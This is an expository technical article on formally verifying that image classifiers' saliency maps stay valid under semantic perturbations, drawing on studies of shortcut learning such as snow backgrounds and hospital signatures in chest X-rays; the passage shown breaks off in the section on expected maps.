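# Verifying that an image classifier's saliency map stays valid under semantic perturbations

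## Image classifiers, saliency maps and robustness verification

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". A saliency map is a heatmap of the picture that shows how strongly each pixel influences the label's score. Engineers use these maps to check what a classification is based on, because a classifier can return the right label by relying on background pixels. If the light dims or the object shifts slightly to the left, the picture still shows the same object, so the map should stay on it. The problem is to prove that it does for every amount of dimming or shifting within stated limits.

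Munakata, Urban and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations*, proposed what they believe is the first method for proving that a classifier's saliency map stays valid under semantic perturbations. They call this property attention robustness. "Attention" here means the classifier's response to particular pixels and is unrelated to the attention mechanism of transformers, the network design behind current language models.

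### Scores, labels and ReLU networks

The classifier's input x is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour one, scaled here from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The network computes a score f_j(x) for each class j, and the label is the class with the highest score. Many classifiers then convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which keeps the classes in the same order and so doesn't change the label.

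The network is arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function. Verification work usually uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, u) for a sum u. A neuron is on if its sum is positive, in which case it outputs the sum, and off if its sum is negative, in which case it outputs zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with two inputs and no biases. The first neuron has weights 4 and 1, and the second has weights 0 and −2. The input (0, 1) produces the sums 1 and −2, so the first neuron is on and outputs 1, while the second is off and outputs 0.

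Switching between on and off is the only nonlinear operation in such a network. Convolutional layers, the standard building block for images, also compute weighted sums, and max pooling (keeping the larger of two values) can be written with a ReLU, since max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y. If the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, the neurons that are off contribute nothing, the ones that are on compute weighted sums, and the whole stack of layers reduces to a single linear formula, f_j(x) = a·x + b. A different on/off pattern gives a different a and b.

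Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, describe a ReLU network as a continuous, piecewise linear function. Inputs that share one on/off pattern of neurons form an activation region. Each region is convex, so the straight line between two images in a region never leaves it. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the network, but the number in practice is far lower. When Hanin and Rolnick trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they counted the regions that cross a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. For a network of 60 neurons, that is about 1,800 regions in the slice.

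### The gradient saliency map

If a classifier's score were a linear function of the input, the pixels with large weights would be the ones that matter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extends this idea to deep networks, whose scores are approximately linear near a given image. The weights of this approximation are the components of the gradient, ∂f_j/∂x_i, the rate at which the score of class j changes when only pixel i changes. The saliency map plots the absolute value of this derivative for each pixel, taking the largest of the three channel values if the image is in colour. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network and requires no annotation beyond the labels used in training. The paper uses raw scores rather than softmax probabilities, since a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

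Munakata and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. An image has three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with brightness 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The score of class 1 is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the score of class 2 is ReLU(x₁ + x₃). The scores are 1.5 and 1.1, so the classifier labels the image class 1. Both neurons are active, so a small increase in x₁ or x₂ raises the class 1 score by the same amount, while x₃ has no effect on it. The saliency map for class 1 is therefore (1, 1, 0). Every class has its own map, even if it is not the predicted label, and the map for class 2 is (1, 0, 1).

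The map gives the first two pixels equal weight although one is twice as bright as the other. A gradient measures what happens when a pixel changes, which is a different quantity from how much of the present score that pixel supplies. (Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value gives (1, 0.5, 0), which does add up to the score of 1.5.)

For a ReLU network, the linear approximation is exact inside an activation region, so the gradient, and therefore the saliency map, is constant there. The map can change only when a neuron switches on or off. Suppose the second pixel in the example instead enters the score of class 1 as ReLU(x₂ − 0.3), so that it counts only when it is brighter than 0.3. The map at the original image is still (1, 1, 0). If all three pixels are darkened by the same amount, the map stays the same until the darkening reaches 0.2. Just past that point, the new neuron switches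 off and the map changes to (1, 0, 0). One gradient computation therefore gives the map for a whole region, and the exact search method for attention robustness relies on this.

There is some evidence that such maps highlight the right part of real photographs. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose training took localisation into account. That is respectable for a network trained only on image labels. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which a map shows what drives the prediction, and researchers have raised serious doubts about it.

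The gradient map is one attribution method among many, an attribution method being any procedure that assigns each pixel a share in the prediction. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, compare twelve of them, which come from a handful of families:

- Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a reference image, for instance a black one, to the actual image.
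- Class activation maps weight the coarse feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their importance for the class; Grad-CAM, a popular variant, takes the weights from gradients.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and redistributes the score backwards through the layers, with rules that keep the total constant.
- Masking methods cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this systematically to find which parts of a scene matter for the classification, and a later method, RISE, uses many random masks and averages the results.

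"Saliency map" without further qualification will mean the gradient map.

### Pixel norms and semantic perturbations

Most robustness researchers study whether a classifier's label stays the same when an image's pixels change slightly, and they measure the size of the change with a norm of the difference between the two images. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. A norm-bounded perturbation is any change whose norm is at most a chosen bound ε. In the field's 2026 annual competition, one benchmark on CIFAR-10 (colour images of 32 by 32 pixels) has an L∞ bound of 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

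A semantic perturbation is a change with a physical meaning, such as darkening, shifting or covering, controlled by a few parameters. Munakata and colleagues write darkening as ReLU(x − β), which subtracts a single parameter β from every pixel value and sets any negative result to zero.

Norms are a poor measure of semantic perturbations such as darkening. Darkening a CIFAR-10 image by 5% of full scale changes each of its 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values by 0.05, assuming none reaches zero. The L∞ norm of this change is 0.05, almost 13 times the competition budget. Its L2 norm is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8, whereas turning one pixel from black to white has an L2 norm of only √3, about 1.7. The L2 norm also grows with resolution. For VGG-16, a well-known ImageNet classifier with 150,528 input values, the same faint darkening has an L2 norm above 19.

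Raising the budget to 0.05 would include the darkened images, but the proof would then have to cover every image in which each of the 3,072 values moves up or down independently by as much as 0.05. The darkened images form a single line through that enormous set. A classifier may well be safe on the line but fail elsewhere in the set, and then the proof fails too.

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, measured how much certified range is lost when a semantic change is converted into pixel ranges. They converted a range of lightness changes into the range it allows for each pixel, gave that to a norm-based verifier, and searched for the largest change it could certify. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, this averaged 0.00043 on a lightness scale from 0 to 1. They then wrote the lightness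 change as extra network layers in front of the classifier, so that the combined network took the single lightness parameter as input instead of the pixels. The certified range rose to 0.047, and to 0.244 once they split the parameter range into smaller intervals. A plain search for misclassifications succeeded at 0.263 on average, which left little room for further improvement. Most of the weakness of the norm-based result therefore came from how the problem was formulated, and Munakata and colleagues adopted the extra layers for their own method.

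### Testing and verification

Classification is robust to a semantic perturbation if the label stays the same for every parameter value in a given range. Testing checks this only at sample values. It takes little compute and works on networks of any size, but it can miss errors between the samples. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of testing a million evenly spaced rotation angles between 0° and 90°. A classifier that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° could still be wrong at some angle in between. When the parameter has only finitely many values, as with shifts by whole pixels, testing all of them is enough to prove robustness, and in their experiments on small images this took about a second or less on average. Brightness and rotation vary continuously, so no finite set of samples covers every value.

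Verification covers the whole range at once. In the general form that Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) use in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the verifier must show that whenever an input lies in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. It can answer that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is unknown. Liu and colleagues define two qualities of a verifier:

- It is sound if the property really holds whenever it answers "holds".
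- It is complete if it never answers "unknown", and answers "violated" only when the property really is violated.

Exact verifiers analyze the network's actual piecewise-linear function and can be both sound and complete. Approximate verifiers compute a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain every possible output, often by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. If everything in this set is acceptable, the real outputs must be too, so the method is sound. If part of the set is unacceptable, the result is inconclusive, because the real outputs may lie elsewhere in the set. *FAME* (2026), a work on formally verified explanations, calls this outcome "don't know".

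The three-pixel example (in its original form) shows how that happens. When the image is darkened by any β from 0 to 0.3, the gap between the two scores is x₂ − x₃, which never falls below 0.2, so the label does not change. A crude approximate verifier tracks only the interval in which each pixel lies (x₁ between 0.7 and 1, x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, x₃ between 0 and 0.1). From these intervals it computes that the score of class 1 is at least 0.9 and the score of class 2 is at most 1.1. The possible scores overlap, so the verifier returns "unknown", because it does not account for the pixels darkening together. Splitting the range of β into three equal parts solves this but requires three runs instead of one. In each part, the lowest possible score of class 1 exceeds the highest possible score of class 2 (1.3 against 1.1, then 1.1 against 0.9, then 0.9 against 0.8).

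Huang and colleagues note that verification is typically NP-hard even for simple conditions on inputs and outputs, so in practice the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with network size. They also list a weaker kind of result, the statistical guarantee, which attaches an error tolerance to the claim when a full proof is infeasible.

Even a sound verifier usually proves its result for an idealised network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed classifier uses floating-point arithmetic and rounds at every step. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, yet in 2026 the organisers still had to create a separate category for counterexamples that meet the output condition only to within 0.0001 when a standard program runs the network. Ladner and colleagues concede that for inputs very close to a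 decision boundary, the verdict can depend on numerical details of how the network is executed.

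## Why a correct and stable label is not enough

Munakata and colleagues argue that a proof of classification robustness is too little for safety-critical uses, and that nobody should accept a classification with an invalid basis there, even if the label is correct. They make the case in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A classifier can return the right label for an invalid reason: the pixels that determine the label do not belong to the object.
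2. A robustness proof covers only a range of changes around the images that the engineers chose.
3. A classifier with an invalid basis is likely to fail outside that range, because the link between, say, a background and an object may hold in the collected images and nowhere else.
4. A proof that the label is stable therefore does not, on its own, justify using the classifier where its errors could injure people.

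The definition of robustness limits the range a proof covers. Whether classifiers rely on the wrong pixels, and whether they fail because of it, are empirical questions. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who changed an image's background, or took images from a new source, and measured the effect on accuracy.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The example that Munakata and colleagues cite comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They biased the classifier on purpose to find out whether people would notice, so the example doesn't show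 how often classifiers learn such patterns without being set up to.

"Why Should I Trust You?" reports an experiment on how people inspect classifiers. The subjects were 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but a husky on snow was labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow was labelled "husky". Ten students trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. They then saw the same images with explanations from LIME, the paper's attribution method, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. This time only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small and the classifier's reliance on snow was a crude flaw, but more than half of a fairly expert group missed it when they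 had only labels to go on.

The same paper has a less contrived example, which uses text instead of images. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was right on 94.0% of the test posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects, where guessing would give 50%. The posts contained author names and header lines that gave the answer away, and the web pages did not. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of these features by hand, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the posts and rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing between the two versions by test accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

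### Backgrounds in object recognition

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much ordinary image classifiers depend on the background. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, insect and so on), separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them. They first trained classifiers on images in which the object was blacked out or covered with tiles of background. These classifiers were right about 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, so the background alone carries a good deal of information about the class.

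To see whether normally trained classifiers use that information, they pasted each object onto a random background from its own class and then onto a random background from any class. Both sets of images contain the same cut-and-paste artefacts, so the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of a matching background. The difference was 6–14 percentage points for classifiers trained on all of ImageNet and 13–22 points for classifiers trained only on the nine classes.

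These figures are averages over random backgrounds, and the worst backgrounds have a much larger effect. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier return the background's class. One background, an insect photograph with the insect removed, made the classifier label 52% of the objects from other classes "insect". The object was intact in all of these images. A proof that the original photograph keeps its label under dimming does not cover the same object in front of that background.

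More recent evidence suggests that classifiers are still sensitive to the background, although more accurate ones tended to be less so in earlier work. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and the vision-language model CLIP. They placed cut-out objects on 1,137 backgrounds whose own objects they had removed and painted over. They then ranked the pairings by how far apart the object's class and the background's class lie in the weights of ten trained classifiers. Accuracy fell with distance for all 35 models, including CLIP, which is trained on text as well as images. The drop between the closest and most distant pairings was about 9 to 19 points.

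When the images showed only the background, an answer still counted as correct if it named the missing object's class. Six representative models, choosing from 1,000 classes, were correct on 13.3% of these images on average. Across all 35 models, the top five guesses included the correct class for up to about 40% of the images.

For a minority of backgrounds, more often human-made environments, accuracy rose with distance instead of falling. Measuring distance with a dictionary hierarchy or with language gave differently shaped curves. The models that Bersch and colleagues feature most prominently (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, CLIP) are standard research models several years old, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the largest multimodal systems of 2026.

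### Hospitals in place of diseases

Swapped backgrounds are artificial, but chest X-rays provide a test with natural changes, since a diagnostic classifier that works in one hospital will eventually be used in another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai in New York, the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network in Indiana. The share of images with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

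Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new images from those two hospital systems but 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the new Mount Sinai and NIH images. A separate network identified the hospital from the image correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

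None of this proves that the pneumonia network relied on which hospital an image came from, because hospitals also differ in patients, equipment and labelling. To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each system.

| Pneumonia rate in training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new images from these two systems | AUC in Indiana |
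|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital becomes more predictive of the disease, the network performs better on data from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on data from elsewhere. This is direct evidence that an invalid basis predicts failure on new data. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contains only 39 pneumonia cases, but they fall as the imbalance grows in either direction.

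Using a classifier in only one hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated inpatient X-rays from emergency-department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

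In an extreme case from 2020, many developers of COVID-19 detectors took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positives came from a repository of 408 images, many cropped from scientific publications, and the negatives from the NIH's collection of 112,120 images. Networks trained on this dataset lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

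Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges and the small markers that technicians use to show left and right. To test whether the markers affected the classifier's output, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with that of swapping random patches of the same size. The marker from the positive image raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and random patches had significantly smaller effects. The experiment independently confirmed that the classifier relied on an invalid feature the map had highlighted.

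### When the basis changes and the label does not

In all of these studies, the basis was invalid from the start. Munakata and colleagues are more concerned with a basis that is valid for the original image but becomes invalid as the image changes, and they give two cases.

In one example, a handwritten "8" from the MNIST dataset is gradually darkened. The classifier returns "8" at every step, but the saliency map degrades until it no longer follows the digit. The label can match the original even when the image is too dark for a person to see anything in it, so verifying only the label gives a range that is far too large.

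Enough darkening turns every image into the same black rectangle, and the classifier still has to give it a label. Suppose that label is "8". Every image of an "8" is then labeled correctly when it is completely black. If the label is also correct at every darkening level in between, a verifier will correctly report that it is robust over the entire range, even though a "3" darkened by the same amount would also be labeled "8". The black rectangle's saliency map is the same whatever the original image was, so it can't follow any particular digit. Comparing that map with the expected one therefore detects a failure that checking the label misses.

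The basis for a prediction can also change while the image remains fully visible. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes photographs that keep their label after a flip or a rotation, although the regions behind the prediction shift to a different part of the scene. For a vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the paper's score for attribution stability under such changes was only 0.14. Training the network to use corresponding regions before and after the change raised the score to 0.27 but lowered accuracy by 0.28 points.

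In the other case, a classifier may keep its label when an image is moderately dark or when a faint patch covers part of it, but fail when both happen together. Munakata and colleagues explain this by saying that darkening can shift the classifier's response to pixels that should not matter, and a change in those pixels can then alter the label.

In a two-pixel example of this mechanism, the object pixel o has brightness 1 and the background pixel b has brightness 0. The score of class 1 is o, and the score of class 2 is 0.1 + 2·ReLU(b − o + 0.5). The ReLU is off at first, so the scores are 1 and 0.1, and small changes to b affect neither.

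- Darkening by 0.6 leaves o at 0.4 and b at 0. The neuron switches on and the scores are 0.4 and 0.3. The label is still class 1, but the saliency map for class 2 has gone from (0, 0) to (2, 2), so the background now counts.
- A reflection that adds 0.2 to the background pixel of the original image leaves the neuron off. The scores remain 1 and 0.1.
- Darkening followed by the reflection gives scores of 0.4 and 0.7, and the label is wrong.

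An engineer who checked each change separately would have found two stable labels. The map, however, had already changed under darkening alone.

Verifying the label over both parameters at once would also have caught this error. But ten kinds of perturbation form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and each combination needs its own run. If a collapsed map were a reliable sign of a dangerous perturbation, engineers could examine those perturbations first.

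Munakata and colleagues observed a link between a collapsed map and later errors, but they don't report how often a collapse preceded an error or how often it was a false alarm, so its reliability as a warning is unclear. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, found a related pattern when they altered images to cause errors in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Strong changes to a few pixels drew the saliency map towards those pixels, and slight changes to all pixels made it more diffuse. But they show examples rather than frequencies, and their altered images are already misclassified, so they can't establish that the map changes before the label does.

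### Replies to the argument

Limiting the range to images that people can still recognise is a sensible response to the darkened "8", and it removes the most embarrassing results. But it requires a criterion beyond the stable label, which does not show where the meaningful part of the range ends. Human visibility is an awkward criterion because a faint digit disappears sooner than a bold one, so the limit would have to differ from image to image. It also does not help with the flipped photographs or with a classifier that responds to snow in broad daylight.

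A more serious alternative is to test the classifier on swapped backgrounds. This measures behaviour directly, without relying on a saliency map that may be wrong, and it suggests a remedy, which is to train on random backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues did this, the classifier's accuracy on such images was 17.3 points higher than that of the ordinary classifier. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone was 15%, barely above chance, and in the examples they show, its saliency maps highlight more of the object. For photographs with a separable background, swapping is probably the better first check. But anyone who recommends it already accepts that a correct label is not enough, since the only reason to swap backgrounds is to find out what that label depends on.

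Swapping also has limits. It covers only the backgrounds that somebody tried, and the gap between an average loss of 6 to 22 points and a worst case of 87.5% shows how much random trials can miss. The tester also has to know what to swap, and the signature of a hospital may not be confined to one part of the image. In the study by Zech and colleagues, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty. Testing at another hospital is the natural substitute, but DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in the same way in both of their datasets, so a network that relied on positioning could pass the external test. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

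Saliency maps share part of this weakness. A map shows where the influential pixels are, but not which of their properties matter. If a scanner leaves a characteristic texture across the whole image, a network can respond to that texture inside the lungs, and its map will highlight the lungs, just as a radiologist would want.

The most fundamental objection is that what a classifier responds to would not matter if its label were correct under all operating conditions. This is logically right, since a classifier that never errs in use harms nobody through its errors. Using context is not always a fault, either. Xiao and colleagues note that people also use the surroundings to recognise objects, and their classifier trained on random backgrounds was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Bersch and colleagues found that models lost 12 to 16 points when shown the object without its natural context.

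It is hard to show that tests cover "all operating conditions". Zech and colleagues discuss the case of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays labelled with this condition therefore show a tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube. It could do well in every hospital that treats such patients in the usual way, and then miss the condition in an emergency department, where the patient has just arrived and has no tube yet. The tests should have included untreated patients, but the results would not suggest that they were missing, whereas a saliency map centred on the tube would. The basis for a label is therefore useful evidence as long as there are operating conditions that nobody thought to test.

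That evidence is strong for failures where a classifier relies on an image's background or source hospital and the association then breaks, but weaker for failures where only the basis for the label shifts under a perturbation. If such shifts were a major cause of errors, training a network to avoid them should reduce errors noticeably. On the full ImageNet task, the method of Jiao and colleagues improved average accuracy on transformed images by 0.55 points for one network and 0.33 for another, while accuracy on unchanged images fell by up to 0.30 points. These gains are modest, though average accuracy is not a sensitive measure of rare, dangerous errors.

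Attention robustness, the property that Munakata and colleagues propose to verify, also does not fully match the argument. It compares the map of the changed image with the map of the original, not with the outline of the object. A classifier that responds to snow in the original photograph and keeps responding to the same snow as the light fades therefore satisfies the property. Engineers must separately establish that the original map lies on the object.

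## Stating the property to be verified

The requirement that "the map should stay on the object" is too vague to verify. A verifiable property must specify which changes the image may undergo and how large they may be, what map to expect after each change, how to measure the distance between the expected and actual maps, and how much distance to accept. Munakata and colleagues specify all of these in their definition of attention robustness, but their threshold and their use of the original map as the standard both leave gaps.

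### Perturbations and their range

Munakata and colleagues write g(θ, x) for the image that results when a perturbation with parameters θ acts on an image x. They build g from simple steps, each with its own parameter, and a step whose parameter is 0 leaves the image alone. The origin of the perturbation space Θ is therefore the unchanged image. Their experiments combine three kinds of step:

- Darkening is ReLU(x − β), as before. Brightening adds a value instead.
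- A patch adds a value (its density) to every pixel in a rectangle. The rectangle's position and size are constants, so the density is the only parameter. The object shows through a faint patch, while a patch of density 1 is solid white.
- Translation moves the image along one axis.

The order of the steps has a physical meaning. The encoding that Munakata and colleagues use moves the image before adding the patch, so the patch stays where it is, like dirt on a lens. If the patch came first, it would move with the scene, like a sticker on a road sign. The result also depends on when the program clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. If a pixel of brightness 0.3 loses 0.5 to darkening and then gains 0.4 from a patch, it ends at 0.2 if the program clips once at the end, as theirs does, and at 0.4 if the program clips after every step.

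Fading light can be modeled by scaling pixel values as well as by subtracting from them, and a proof for one model doesn't cover the other. When a lamp dims to half its strength, a sensor with a linear response records half of every value, so pixels of brightness 1, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05. Subtracting 0.5 instead gives 0.5, 0 and 0, which erases the fainter parts of the object.

The range of each parameter should come from the conditions of use. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) sets ranges this way for a wildfire detector that Elbit Systems developed for aircraft. The detector looks for fires so distant that each covers less than a pixel, and the infrared sensor's optics blur each one into neighbouring pixels. The amount of blur varies between sensors, so the range of the blur parameter reflects manufacturing variation. The lower bound on fire intensity comes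 from simulated trials and the upper bound from the sensor's limits.

For a given image, Munakata and colleagues look for regions η within Θ where the property always holds and regions where it always fails, rather than a single yes or no for all of Θ. This tells an engineer how much darkening the classifier tolerates, which is more useful than knowing only that it doesn't tolerate the full range.

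### Writing a perturbation as network layers

For a fixed image x, the score f_j(g(θ, x)) depends only on θ. If g is itself a small ReLU network, g and the classifier form one larger ReLU network whose input is θ. Mohapatra and colleagues introduced this construction to verify predicted labels.

Darkening needs one extra neuron per pixel, with weight −1 on β and the pixel's original brightness as its bias. For the image with pixel brightnesses 1, 0.5 and 0.1, these neurons compute ReLU(1 − β), ReLU(0.5 − β) and ReLU(0.1 − β). At β = 0.3 they output 0.7, 0.2 and 0, which the classifier receives as its input pixels. When Munakata and colleagues combine several steps, they clip each value v by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(v)). This takes two neurons per pixel, or 1,568 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

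Multiplying an original pixel value by a parameter gives an expression that is still linear in the parameter, because the pixel value is a constant. Mohapatra and colleagues write a joint change of brightness and contrast as (1 + c)·x + b, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, which needs a single ReLU layer. *DeepCert* (2021), a method for verifying classifiers under changes that occur in practice, models the simpler case of haze as (1 − ε)·x + ε·C, a blend of the image with the fog colour C. Refaeli and colleagues vary the strength of a fire by adding s·t to a background image, where t is the fire's pattern and s its intensity. This requires one linear layer.

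Piecewise-linear layers cannot always represent two such steps in a row exactly, because the steps' parameters may multiply each other. For example, if an image shifts by an amount t and its contrast then changes by c, the result contains the product c·t, which is not piecewise linear.

Translation by a whole pixel only copies values from one place to another. To make it continuous, Munakata and colleagues interpolate between neighbouring positions. For a shift of one pixel to the right, pixel i becomes

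x_i + t·(x_{i−1} − x_i), with t between 0 and 1,

which is linear in t. At t = 0.5, the row (0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), so a half-pixel shift spreads a bright dot over two pixels. This is reasonable between neighbouring positions. A direct blend between an image and its copy ten pixels away would be a double exposure, so a longer shift should proceed pixel by pixel, with a new blend for each.

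Mohapatra and colleagues avoid interpolation by testing every whole-pixel position, but they point out that the number of cases grows combinatorially when several discrete changes are combined.

For continuous colour changes, the advantage of the extra layers over norm-based certificates depends on the baseline. Mohapatra and colleagues tested the crudest baseline, which gives every pixel the same bound, and a fairer one, which gives each pixel its own. Across hue, saturation and lightness on four networks, the extra layers alone certified ranges about 8 to 47 times as large as the fairer baseline did. Splitting the parameter range into intervals raised this to between 20 and about 240 times. In their introduction, they claim an advantage of two to three orders of magnitude before splitting, which is generous, since the same results give factors of 40 to 110 even against the crudest baseline.

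### Rotation, camera motion and blur

Rotation is harder to express as ReLU layers. At most angles, an original pixel contributes nothing to a given output pixel, but within a very small range of angles it may contribute almost everything. Linear bounds on this contribution are loose unless the range of angles is tiny. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40,000 intervals to get good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

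They also prove a result that explains part of the difficulty. If a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. They show two rotated images of a "3" whose average looks like an "8". A good classifier should label the average "8", so no single pass can certify both rotated images as "3", however well the classifier handles rotation.

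To fix this, they compute bounds for many small intervals, merge them neuron by neuron, and then build one set of linear bounds from the result. Combined with separate runs for every half degree, this raised the average certified rotation for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network from 0.006° to 14.81°. A plain search found misclassifications at 37.53° on average, so a wide gap remained. The gap was much smaller for a fully connected MNIST network (46.24° certified, 51.42° for the search).

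Other researchers have focused on tighter bounds for the pixels. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader et al., 2019) presented DeepG, which handles any composition of geometric transformations. It samples a transformation's parameters, then uses optimisation to find linear bounds that also hold between the samples. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces the single line above or below each pixel's curve with several line segments. The method first fits the segments to sampled values, so they may cross the curve between samples. It then calculates the largest possible violation from a limit on how fast the gap between curve and segment can change, and moves the segment outward by that amount to make the bound valid everywhere. For example, if the limit is 0.1 per degree and the samples are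 1° apart, the gap can exceed the larger of its values at two neighbouring samples by at most 0.05.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend this approach to a moving camera. They assume a flat scene, such as a traffic sign or a runway, so that a formula (a homography) maps the image from one viewpoint onto the image from another. When the camera could turn sideways by up to 5°, they certified the label for 25% of MNIST images, 7% of CIFAR-10 images and none of the traffic signs. They also certified no traffic signs under the other five camera motions they tried, but 178 of the traffic-sign runs across all six motions hit a time limit, so this doesn't prove that every image has a counterexample. For a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of test images under movements of 10 cm and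 1% under rotations of 1°.

On CIFAR-10, they took about 1,859 seconds on average to bound the pixels and 41 seconds to verify the network. For the larger traffic-sign networks, bounding took 293 seconds and verification took 5,324. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, addresses this computing time with tighter bounds, computed on graphics processors, for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends this work to controllers that act on camera images.

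For blur, Refaeli and colleagues had only the sensor manufacturer's simulation, which contains operations that verifiers don't support. They trained a small neural network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The proof holds for the imitation and applies to the sensor only as far as the imitation is accurate. Verifying the blur property, which has four parameters, was also much harder than verifying the fire intensity property, which has one. Every intensity query finished in under five minutes.

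All of these verifiers certify a label or a score, and upper and lower bounds on the pixels are enough to bound a score. Extending them to saliency maps is harder because the exact search for attention robustness has to follow the neurons' actual on/off patterns, which requires a piecewise-linear g. Munakata and colleagues say their method applies to any perturbation that piecewise-linear layers can represent or approximate accurately enough. Their experiments cover brightness, patches and translation.

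### The map to expect

Munakata and colleagues took the idea of an expected map from work on training. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Attention Consistency under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification*, proposed that if an image flips, shifts, rotates or changes size, the regions behind each label should do the same. If M(I) is the map for an image I and T is the transformation, the condition is

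T(M(I)) = M(T(I)).

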